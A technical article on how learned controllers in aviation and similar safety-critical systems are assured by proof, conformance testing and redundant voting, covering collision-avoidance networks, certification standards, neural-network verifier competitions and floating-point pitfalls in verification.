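# Assuring Machine-Learned Controllers in Safety-Critical Systems by Proof, Testing and Redundant Voting

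## Learned controllers and the three ways of assuring them

A learned controller is a component, usually a neural network, that steers a machine or advises its operator. Its behaviour comes from a training procedure that adjusts thousands or millions of numbers until the output fits a set of examples, whereas in conventional control software a programmer writes each rule. Makers of aircraft, cars and industrial plants have begun to use learned controllers, sometimes because nobody can write the rules by hand (for recognising a runway in fog, for example) and sometimes because a network does an existing job in far less memory.

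A wrong output from such a controller can kill people, so its maker has to show that it is safe enough. Engineers can use three older methods. They can prove mathematically that the controller meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. They can run many tests against that specification. Or they can install several separately developed versions and use the output that most of them produce.

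### A network that tells pilots to climb or descend

Aircraft collision avoidance is a standard example in this research. Airliners carry a system called TCAS II, which detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if a collision threatens. Its planned successor, ACAS X, takes its advice from a precomputed table that scores every possible instruction for every combination of positions and speeds on a grid. The full table is too big for the aircraft. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put the computation's raw output at hundreds of gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of working memory. A neural network trained to imitate the table needs much less memory.

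Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built an open, simplified stand-in called VerticalCAS. It has five inputs:

- the altitude of the other aircraft (the "intruder") relative to one's own, from 8,000 feet below to 8,000 feet above
- one's own vertical speed
- the intruder's vertical speed
- the time left until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation, from 0 to 40 seconds
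- the previous advisory

The system scores nine possible advisories once a second and issues the one with the highest score. The advisories range from "clear of conflict" through "do not climb" and "do not descend" to orders to climb or descend at at least 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute. The system is meant to prevent near midair collisions, which Julian and Kochenderfer define as a separation of less than 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

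If the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the pilot in the model accelerates upwards at between 8.33 and 16.2 feet per second squared, roughly a quarter to a half of gravity, until the aircraft reaches that rate. Meanwhile the intruder may accelerate up or down by as much as an eighth of gravity. A second later the network receives new inputs, which depend partly on its last advisory. Engineers call the controller, together with the machine and surroundings it acts on, a closed loop. A single output is hard to judge in a closed loop because the next advisory may correct a poor one, and a run of advisories that each look reasonable may still end in a collision.

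The table behind VerticalCAS comes from an equation that the computer applies over and over until the scores settle:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the score for giving advisory a in state s. R is the immediate reward, which penalizes unsafe encounters and lesser problems such as needless alerts and reversals of direction. T is the probability that the encounter moves to state s′. The sum is taken over all next states, and the maximum over the advisories a′ in each. The factor γ discounts future rewards. The grid has 36.4 million states.

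Julian and Kochenderfer then trained nine small networks on the scores, one for each possible previous advisory. They considered only intruders in level flight, which removed another input and left three. Each network passes the three inputs through five layers of 25 units. Each layer multiplies its inputs x by a grid of weights W, adds offsets b and replaces negative results with zero, giving max(0, Wx + b). Training penalized errors that could change which advisory scored best far more than other errors, multiplying the penalty by 320 when the best advisory was scored too low. Storage fell from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes, and the networks' advisory matched the table's 94.9% of the time.

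Many of the disagreements in the remaining one case in twenty may occur where either of two advisories would be acceptable. But a wrong advisory can also send the pilot towards the other aircraft, and the percentage does not distinguish between the two kinds of disagreement.

### How aviation assures ordinary software

Airborne software normally gains approval through DO-178C, a standard published jointly by the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. Developers derive the software's requirements from the aircraft's needs, refine them into a detailed design, and write code to match. They record which code implements each requirement and which tests check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements, and must explain any code that no requirement calls for.

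For the most critical software, the tests must come from the requirements and also thoroughly exercise the decisions in the code. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, points out that this rule also forces developers to write requirements about as detailed as the branches of the program, and exposes code that no test based on the requirements can reach.

How much of this work a developer must do depends on the development assurance level, a grade from A (most critical) to E. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*, a NASA study of the standard, counts 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B and 63 at level C. Level E has none. The grade depends on how severe a failure would be, and each severity also has a tolerable failure rate. The severities and rates below are for large aeroplanes and come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the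 US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

| Severity of the failure | Typical harm | Tolerable average rate per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | B |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries; much smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | C |
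| Minor | Discomfort; slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, as the FAA recounts, British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That allowed one per ten million hours for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided this rate equally among them, so the limit applies to each kind of failure separately. It is based on round numbers.

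Meeting the limit is not enough, because the FAA's rules also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. The limit varies with the aircraft. For a typical light single-engine aeroplane, the FAA's 2011 guidance allows one catastrophic failure per million hours and pairs that limit with level C.

The table sets limits on how often something fails, but the objectives of DO-178C all concern whether the software is correct. This leaves unexplained why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate, which Rushby calls a conundrum. He favours the explanation that the extra work raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure. The chance of failure is then the chance that the software is imperfect, multiplied by the chance that imperfect software fails.

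Correct software can still be dangerous if the requirements are wrong. Holloway finds that DO-178C implicitly assumes correctness is enough for safety, provided that separate safety work on the whole aircraft has supplied the right requirements. In 2011 Rushby wrote that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error. In the two later Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor.

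### Random faults and design faults

Failure rates suit parts that break at random. Memory chips, for example, fail at different times in different aircraft, so engineers can count the failures and calculate a rate. They can also add a spare. If each of two units fails on average once in 100,000 hours, independently of the other, the chance that both fail in any given hour is one in ten billion.

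A systematic fault is a mistake in the requirements, design or implementation. It is present in every copy from the start and takes effect whenever the triggering input arrives. Three computers running the same faulty program will agree on the wrong answer, so the extra computers add no protection against the fault. The FAA's definition of a "single failure" reflects this by including any set of failures that cannot be shown to be independent.

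Estimating the rate of such faults is much harder. Rapita Systems, a vendor of software verification tools, says the industry has no agreed way to do it, which is why aviation relies on development assurance. The committee drafting a standard for machine learning in aviation makes the same distinction. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide presentation of the draft, treats failures of the supporting hardware as random, but treats a deployed model as software and therefore as either correct or incorrect.

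The errors of a trained network are systematic in this sense. Once training ends and the weights are fixed, the VerticalCAS networks perform fixed arithmetic, so the same encounter produces the same advisory on every aircraft that carries them. The 5.1% disagreement with the table comes from a fixed set of situations, and how often an aircraft meets one of them depends on the traffic.

### Where learning breaks the chain

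DO-178C assumes that people decide what the software should do, write it down and then build it. With a learned controller, much of the intent is in the training data. For VerticalCAS, that data is the table, which is based on the penalties that somebody chose for alerts and near collisions. No written requirement determines which advisory the network gives at a relative altitude of 430 feet. EASA (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, told a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026 that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and the learning process that produced it.

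Tracing each requirement to its implementation also fails. The nine VerticalCAS networks each consist of 2,934 weights and offsets, or 26,406 numbers in total. None of these numbers stands for a rule such as "do not descend if the intruder is below", and changing one can shift the scores in many encounters at once. An engineer can trace the whole file to the training run that made it, but cannot point to the part that implements a given requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the usual measures of how thoroughly tests exercise the code also become less meaningful.

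Bezzecchi and colleagues are right to insist that the outputs of a network with fixed weights are not random. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares aviation certification with AI governance, is wrong about such networks when it describes the output of learned systems as non-deterministic by design. It also quotes an earlier aviation report that more exactly describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". Training makes the network fit most of the examples but does not guarantee that it fits any particular one.

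The training examples also leave out some inputs. The 65 altitude values in the VerticalCAS grid lie 250 feet apart on average, and between them the network outputs whatever its weights produce. It would also return nine scores for an intruder 9,000 feet above, outside the range of the table, without indicating a problem. VerticalCAS is a favourable case, because the table supplies a right answer at every grid point. For a controller that works from camera images, developers have only a sample of labelled pictures.

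Regulators hope to fill the gap with "learning assurance". According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's definition requires developers to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the trained component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, and that it copes with new and disturbed inputs. ED-324, the standard that would spell this out, is still a draft. EUROCAE's target publication date is 31 December 2026.

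A learned controller may also make different kinds of errors from a person. Tired or overloaded pilots tend to err in ways that other pilots recognise, and more often when the situation is hard, so examiners know roughly where to probe. A network's errors need not follow human ideas of difficulty. It might handle a difficult encounter perfectly and fail in one that looks routine to any pilot, or give opposite advice for two situations that nobody could tell apart. Every copy of a network also has the same weak spots, whereas pilots differ from one another. If learned controllers do err in these ways, and incidents with driverless cars are one place to look for evidence, then a test that is adequate for human operators may reveal little about a machine.

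### What would count as acceptable assurance

Acceptable assurance means justified confidence that failures of a stated severity stay below a stated rate in a stated domain. Engineers call this the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as places, weather, speeds and traffic. The argument and evidence for such a claim make up a safety case, which, by the definition Holloway cites, always concerns a given application in a given operating environment.

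For VerticalCAS, a claim of this form might be "We are 99% confident that its advice causes a collision less than once in a billion flight hours, in encounters with a single intruder in level flight." The trained networks have no input for the intruder's vertical speed, so without the words "in level flight" the claim would cover encounters far outside those their designers studied. If the claim didn't specify the severity of the failure, a needless alert would count the same as a collision. The claim needs a level of confidence because evidence is always limited, and even a moderately dangerous system would be expected to complete a short trial without accidents.

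### Proof, conformance testing and voting

A mathematical proof can establish whether a specification holds for every input in a given range. Julian and Kochenderfer calculate limits on the networks' outputs across whole regions of inputs, combine these with the equations of motion, and check whether any sequence of events leads to a near midair collision. The check covers every encounter the model allows, but the guarantee no longer holds if real behaviour falls outside the model, for example if a pilot responds more weakly than the model allows. The guarantee is also only useful if the specification is the right one.

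Conformance testing checks only whether the controller behaves as its specification or reference model requires in the cases tested. The 94.9% agreement with the table is one such result. Extending it to untested cases requires assuming that the tests resemble what the controller will meet in service, in about the same proportions. Christensen and colleagues note that no finite set of tests can certify correctness across a large input space. They therefore check their networks at every point of the grid against the table, which serves as the specification, but this leaves the space between the points unchecked.

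Voting is meant to keep the whole system's output right when one version is wrong. In two-out-of-three voting, the system acts on the output that at least two of three versions share. If each version is wrong with probability p, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong at once is 3p² − 2p³. If three independent networks each departed from the table 5.1% of the time, a majority would do so at once only 0.75% of the time. If all three went wrong in the same encounters, the figure would stay at 5.1%.

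How well voting works depends on how often the versions fail on the same input, which engineers call coincident failure. Three networks trained on the same table may well share weaknesses. Even if they do not, one false altitude reading sent to all three can defeat the vote.

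## Mathematical proof about a single neural network

Engineers who want a proof usually begin with the network alone and leave out the machine it steers. They choose a region X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and ask whether

x ∈ X ⟹ f(x) ∈ Y

holds for every x, where f is the function that the network computes. An input in X whose output lies outside Y is a counterexample.

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, the ACAS X system for uncrewed aircraft, which advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Researchers have worked on the same 45 networks for years. Each network takes five numbers that describe the encounter, passes them through 300 units in six layers, and returns five scores, one for each advisory. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. In one property, X is the set of encounters in which an intruder is straight ahead and closing, and Y is the set of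 outputs in which "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

For a network that reads camera images, nobody can write down the region of all images that show a stop sign. Researchers therefore usually settle for local robustness. They take one image c and require the network to give the same answer for every image x within a small distance ε of it:

‖x − c‖ ≤ ε ⟹ class(x) = class(c)

A proof of this covers one picture and its near copies. What the network does with the next picture remains open.

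A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it can prove every true property.

### Why the problem is hard

Most of these networks, including those of VerticalCAS, consist of ReLU units, which compute max(0, z). A unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs z unchanged. If the on-off state of every unit is fixed, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming can answer the question quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these patterns can never occur, but which ones is not known in advance.

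*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) classifies neural network verification as NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. Finding one, or ruling one out, is as hard as many well-known search problems for which nobody has a method that is always fast.

One can see why by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, known as 3-SAT, has true-or-false variables and clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and asks whether any assignment satisfies every clause. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(B − A − C) then outputs 1 if the assignment breaks this clause and 0 if it does not. With one such unit per clause, the output

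y₁ = 1 − (sum of the clause units)

equals 1 only if every clause holds. The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which mean nothing in the puzzle. To exclude these, two more units per variable compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between. Their sum over all variables is a second output, y₂. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every puzzle.

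This concerns the worst case. A network trained to steer an aircraft is not built to encode a logic puzzle, so it may be much easier to analyse than its number of on-off patterns suggests.

### From case splitting to bounds

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extends the simplex algorithm, the classic method of linear programming, to check properties of neural networks. It treats the linear parts of a network exactly but at first allows a ReLU unit's output to be inconsistent with its input. It then repairs these inconsistencies one by one, and splits a unit into its "on" and "off" cases only when the repairs keep failing. Run times on properties of the ACAS Xu networks ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

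Most later verifiers first calculate limits on what the network can output, and split only where the limits are too loose. A network with two units is enough to show how this works:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

The property to prove is y ≤ 1. It is true, because the network computes the absolute value of x.

Interval bounding requires the least computation of any method. Each unit receives a number between −1 and 1, so each outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 1, because the method does not account for both units depending on the same x, which prevents them from both outputting 1.

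Linear relaxation keeps that connection. Between −1 and 1, the bent curve of ReLU(z) lies on or below the straight line that joins its end points, (z + 1)/2. (For inputs between a negative l and a positive u, the line is u(z − l)/(u − l).) The line and the curve enclose a triangle, hence the name "triangle relaxation". Replacing both units by their lines gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The two x terms cancel and the proof is complete.

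Splitting on the sign of x also works. If x is at least 0, the second unit is off and y = x. If x is at most 0, the first unit is off and y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, and even interval bounds give this limit on each half.

CROWN, a method from 2018, applies linear relaxation to whole networks. It encloses every ReLU between an upper and a lower line and works backwards from the output, using a unit's upper line where the unit raises the output and its lower line where the unit lowers it. The result is an upper limit on the output that is a linear function of the input. Any line αz, where z is the unit's input and α is between 0 and 1, can serve as the lower line, but the choice of α affects how tight the limit is. For example, the two-unit piece from the logic puzzle, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) with x between 0 and 1, has a highest value of one half. Both α = 0 and α = 1 give a limit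 of 1, while α = ½ gives exactly one half. A refinement, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes automatically.

Some properties cannot be proved without splitting, whichever lines one picks. In the logic puzzle, when every variable is one half, the three conditions of each clause add up to one and a half, so no clause unit fires. The upper line for ReLU(2x − 1) is x itself, so the relaxed version of y₂ can be zero. The relaxation therefore always contains a false solution and can never prove that a puzzle has no real one.

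Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier calculates bounds for the whole region X. If they prove the property, it stops. If not, it splits the problem in two, either by halving the range of an input or by fixing one unit as on or off, and tries again on each part. It continues until it has proved the property for every part, found a counterexample or run out of time. Since the bounds come from matrix multiplications, a graphics processor can handle many parts at once.

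The 2026 results on ACAS Xu, where 139 properties have proofs, show what tighter bounds and splitting each contribute. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses CROWN-type bounds without splitting, proved 54. Agate, an unfinished tool that uses interval bounds with splitting, proved 85. The best tools combine tighter bounds with splitting, and five of them proved all 139.

### The yearly competition

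These figures come from VNN-COMP, a competition in which research groups have compared their verifiers every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time scores zero. The organisers run all tools on rented computers of equal cost, and a benchmark (a set of related instances) may take at most six hours. Teams choose their settings before the organisers publish the final test sets.

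The 2025 edition had 16 benchmarks in the regular track, each with votes from at least half of the participants, and nine in an extended track. Seven tools finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that in July 2026 the regular track grew to 24 benchmarks and the number of tools to 13. The table gives the instances each tool solved in the regular track, by proof or by counterexample.

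| Tool | 2025 (of 2,699) | 2026 (of 3,373) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | – | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 2,637 |
| Bright | – | 2,048 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 1,776 |
| n2v | – | 1,677 |
| ACT | – | 1,558 |
| SuperSimple | – | 1,551 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 1,378 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 559 |
| Agate | – | 254 |

α,β-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN with branch and bound, won both times and solved about 95% of the instances in 2025 and 94% in 2026. The runner-up in 2026 is a newcomer. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, and mostly with the model Claude Opus 4.8.

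A high share of solved instances does not predict whether a new network can be verified. The people who propose a benchmark choose its instances and set time limits so that it fits into six hours. In 2025, one benchmark of small sentence classifiers, with about 4,000 parameters each, made up 40% of the total.

Verification tools have clearly improved on ACAS Xu since Reluplex. The competition tests four properties on all 45 networks and six others on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. The time limit is 116 seconds, and in 2026 α,β-CROWN typically found a proof in about two seconds. Three tools solved all 186 instances in each year.

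Of those instances, 47 have a counterexample, so a quarter of the properties are false. That does not mean a quarter of the networks are dangerous. Most of the violations seem to involve one of the ten properties, which requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. A network that violates this property may give a needless alert. Ladner and colleagues also report a new benchmark of 50 monotonicity properties, which require an output to move in only one direction as an input grows, and the ACAS Xu networks violated all of them. None of these properties covers a whole sequence of advisories, which depends on the closed loop.

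### How large a network can be

The networks in the competition range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. Size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In both 2025 and 2026, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances for the largest network, the image classifier VGGNet-16. Those instances allowed changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 pixel values. On two small vision transformers, with about 70,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN solved 125 of 200 instances in 2025 and 123 in 2026.

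The number of undecided units, those that can be either on or off within the region X, matters more. If the region is tiny, most units stay in one state and the network is nearly linear there. One benchmark's generator, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

Results for camera-like inputs are much weaker than for ACAS Xu. One benchmark contains networks that recognise German traffic signs, with pixel changes of 1 to 15 brightness steps. No tool proved any of its 45 instances in either year, and in 2025 α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of them. These networks restrict their weights to plus or minus one to save memory, and nobody had trained them to be robust, so networks without these limitations might do better.

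Developers can train networks to make proofs easier, but this lowers their accuracy. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six such image classifiers and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each test image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best network for changes of 2 brightness steps (out of 255) classified 84% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved it robust on 66%. For changes of 8 steps, the figures fell to 57% and 35%. A perception system with 57% accuracy is no use in a car, even if many of its answers are proved robust.

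### Wrong proofs

The program that produces a proof can be wrong, and VNN-COMP counts wrong answers. A wrong counterexample does little harm, because anyone can check it by running the network on it. A wrong proof is worse and harder to catch. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so they notice a false proof only when another tool produces a counterexample.

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples broke the property on the computer where a tool had found them but not on the computer used for scoring, because the two machines rounded differently. The organisers therefore scored everything twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth.

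| Tool | Wrong answers 2025, no tolerance | Wrong answers 2025, tolerance of a millionth | Wrong answers 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

Between the first column and the second, 433 answers changed from accepted proofs to errors. Of these, 382 came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and whose developer describes its "proofs" as unsound. The other 51 came from tools meant to prove things.

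Some of those 51 may still be correct, because a tolerance makes the property slightly stricter than the one the tool had to prove. That explanation does not apply to SoundnessBench, a set of 50 instances with deliberately hidden counterexamples. CORA "proved" 18 of these false properties and NeuralSAT 12, and both tools earned points for them under the rule without tolerance. The results on an image benchmark with 200 instances are also hard to interpret. NNV took first place there with 190 proofs, while α,β-CROWN managed only 100 and found 29 counterexamples. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong and its score on that benchmark fell to zero. A possible explanation is that one of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees.

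For 2026 the organisers tightened the rule so that a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it meets the input conditions exactly and breaks the property in a fixed reference program. A counterexample whose output misses by no more than one ten-thousandth still earns full points but cannot overturn a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, and their results show its effect. On a new adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 instances, α,β-CROWN returned 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each returned 17 counterexamples. So on at least one instance α,β-CROWN proved a property that another tool refuted, but none of the three lost points.

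The 2026 error counts also need careful reading because they combine false proofs with faulty counterexamples. Agate (not in the table above) had 955 errors, and its author attributed its poor results partly to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. ACT had 10 errors and SuperSimple had 14. α,β-CROWN's only error was on SoundnessBench, which its own team had proposed. Vibecheck, the program written with AI, had none.

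A count of zero errors shows only that nobody caught one. In 2026 ACT returned proofs for all 200 instances of the vision transformer benchmark, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. ACT's method may suit those networks, but the proposers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools, because they removed most instances with counterexamples. An engineer could guard against false proofs by running two verifiers on the same property, but both could have the same bug, because several of the tools use the same CROWN-type bounds and SuperSimple also uses a software library from the α,β-CROWN team.

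### Exact numbers and rounded numbers

Even a verifier with no bugs may prove something about a different network from the one in use. Most verifiers analyze a network that calculates with exact real numbers, while the network in the aircraft or car uses floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and are rounded after every step.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness, which means correct limits on the exact output, from practical soundness, which means correct limits on what the deployed network computes. It proves that the first does not imply the second. The difficulty is that rounding can make a result depend on the order of operations and the precision. In double precision, rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ evaluated from left to right gives 0, because the 1 is lost when 2⁵³ + 1 is rounded, while 2⁵³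 − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

In exact arithmetic, all these sums equal 1. A malicious designer can build such a sum into a network as a switch that makes the network misbehave when the sum comes to 0 instead of 1. Szász and colleagues built networks this way, whose behavior depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic in the environment where they run. Every verifier they tested gave a wrong guarantee for these networks. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because its guarantee would apply to the network as computed exactly, not as it actually runs. On parallel hardware, the order of additions can change from one run to the next.

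Would this ever happen by accident? The best evidence comes from Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. Murray examined a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that does its own sums in exact fractions and comes with a machine-checked proof of its correctness. It applies a simple test. Let m be the gap between the winning score and a rival at input x, and let L be a limit on how fast that gap can change as the input moves. If

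m > L × ε

for every rival, then no input within ε of x can change the winner, at least in exact arithmetic. Because L is a worst-case figure for the whole network, the test is cautious, and one might hope that the caution absorbs the rounding.

The certifier's guarantee does not strictly hold for the real network, which computes in single precision. Murray found pairs of inputs that the certifier had marked as safe but that this network classified differently. The two inputs in each pair were only 0.00000004 to 0.000002 apart, far closer than any disturbance that matters in practice. At the distances for which people use the certifier, 0.141 to 0.3, a search over ordinary test images found no false certificates on any of three normally trained networks.

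Murray then deliberately altered the networks. He added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit recogniser and subtracted the effect in the next layer. The change almost cancels out in exact arithmetic, but single-precision numbers near one million are a sixteenth apart, so rounding errors obscure the small differences that decide the answer. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, against 98.40% before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. Similar changes to two other networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates, the latter being 7.9% of all certificates issued for that network. The search can miss cases, so the true numbers may be higher.

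These results suggest that rounding is a small risk for a network from an honest developer but a serious one for a network from a stranger. Even an honest developer has to check the rounding errors, because the exact-arithmetic proof does not show how large they are.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

One remedy is to account for rounding in the proof. Murray's certifier adds a second term to the test above, a limit on how far rounding can move the scores at any input within ε. It rejected every certificate that the counterexamples had refuted, took milliseconds per input, and lost few certificates on most networks. The older tool ERAN also allows for rounding, but in single precision its GPU version lost nearly all its certificates on four of five networks because its allowance for rounding was so large.

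This approach depends on knowing how the deployed network does arithmetic. Murray assumes standard rounding to the nearest representable number. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds can also cover the deployed network's result if the orders of addition that give the lowest and highest values are known. A manufacturer can make this easier by fixing the processor, number format and order of operations, and then verifying that exact arrangement. Szász and colleagues also mention the option of fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit.

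A second remedy is to prove the verifier itself correct. The certifier by Tobler and colleagues was verified this way and its calculation was flawless, but its certificates could still be false because the theorem behind it assumed that the network used exact arithmetic. Murray's theory closes this gap, and the proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, apart from some standard facts about matrices that it takes as given. But Murray's results came from a separate Python program that nobody has formally verified, so the proof covers the method while the code still relies on ordinary testing.

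The most direct remedy is to verify the code that will run. General-purpose software verifiers already reason about floating-point numbers exactly as a processor does, and companies use them to find bugs in industrial programs. They can catch errors that a network verifier would miss. For example, SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU, computes x/(|x| + 1), which in exact arithmetic never falls as x rises. In single precision it can fall, from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

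Manino and colleagues tested eight such verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code written in C, all with known answers. The pieces ranged from single functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3% and none in the rest, so about one in five verdicts was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time, and giving them explicit code for the mathematical functions hardly helped. Manino and colleagues used the tools' 2024 competition settings, and report that the tools have improved, though unevenly, since the group first released such test cases. An ACAS Xu network that α,β-CROWN handles in two seconds has six layers, so for now the engineer has to choose between quickly proving a property of an idealised network and trying to verify the actual code, which will probably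 fail.

A more promising way to guard against bugs in the verifiers is to have them output their proofs for checking. A verifier that finds a counterexample already outputs the input, which anyone can check. One that finds a proof could output its reasoning in the same way. For the two-unit network above, this record would be the two lines (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2, and a checker would only have to confirm that each lies above its ReLU and that they add up to 1. For a larger network, the record would list all the parts into which branch and bound had cut the region, with the lines used in each. The checker could be a program short enough to verify formally, and it would not matter who or what had written the verifier. Research groups have begun to build verifiers that produce such records. The organisers of VNN-COMP named requiring such records as a long-term goal in both 2025 and 2026, but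 the competition still accepts a bare answer that the property holds.

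## Mathematical proof about the controller and the machine it steers

Verifiers have proved most of the standard properties of the ACAS Xu networks, yet the same networks can steer an aircraft into a near midair collision. Bak and Tran (2022) found such encounters within a minute of computing in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. Even if a network always advises a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and closing, as one of the standard properties requires, the turn may come too late, or the next advisory may reverse it.

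To prove that the aircraft stays safe, engineers also need a model of the plant, which is the machine and its surroundings. The model consists of equations that give the next state from the current state and the controller's output. The proof must cover every sequence of states that the controller and the plant can produce together.

### Collisions under ideal conditions

Bak and Tran modelled conditions that favour the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys each advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They divided the collisions into 1,267,200 small groups by position, heading, speed and previous advisory, and worked backwards from each group. They calculated where the two aircraft must have been one second earlier, ran the networks on those states, and kept only the states in which the networks give the advisory that leads to the collision.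 They repeated this step to trace encounters further back in time. If a trace reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles), where the system is not yet active, an ordinary encounter can end in a collision.

Bak and Tran rounded positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to the networks, to keep the number of network runs finite. Because rounding changes the system slightly, they replayed the suspicious encounters with the original networks, and the aircraft still collided. In one encounter, the aircraft is already moving out of an intruder's path when the network turns it back. In another, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles represent the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input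 range.

Many of the collisions involve a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran limited the controlled aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved in 32 minutes that the two aircraft never collide under the rounded system. The result has little practical use because 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than airliners cruise. At 964 feet per second, they again found a collision using the original networks. The proof also covers only the rounded system, although a manufacturer could build the rounding into the product with some loss of performance.

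Random simulation finds these failures much less reliably. In batches of 1.5 million random encounters, Bak and Tran saw an average of 17 collisions per batch when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude. When the vertical separation was also changing, the average was 0.07 per batch, or one collision in about 21 million encounters. The networks imitate an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so the result does not show that the current version has the same faults.

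### Computing reachable sets

Most tools work forwards from a set of initial states to calculate the reachable set, which is all the states the system can get into from there. In each round, the tool first bounds the controller's outputs over the current set, using the same kind of bounds that network verifiers use. It then puts the set and these outputs through the plant's equations to get the set of possible next states. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the rounds calculated.

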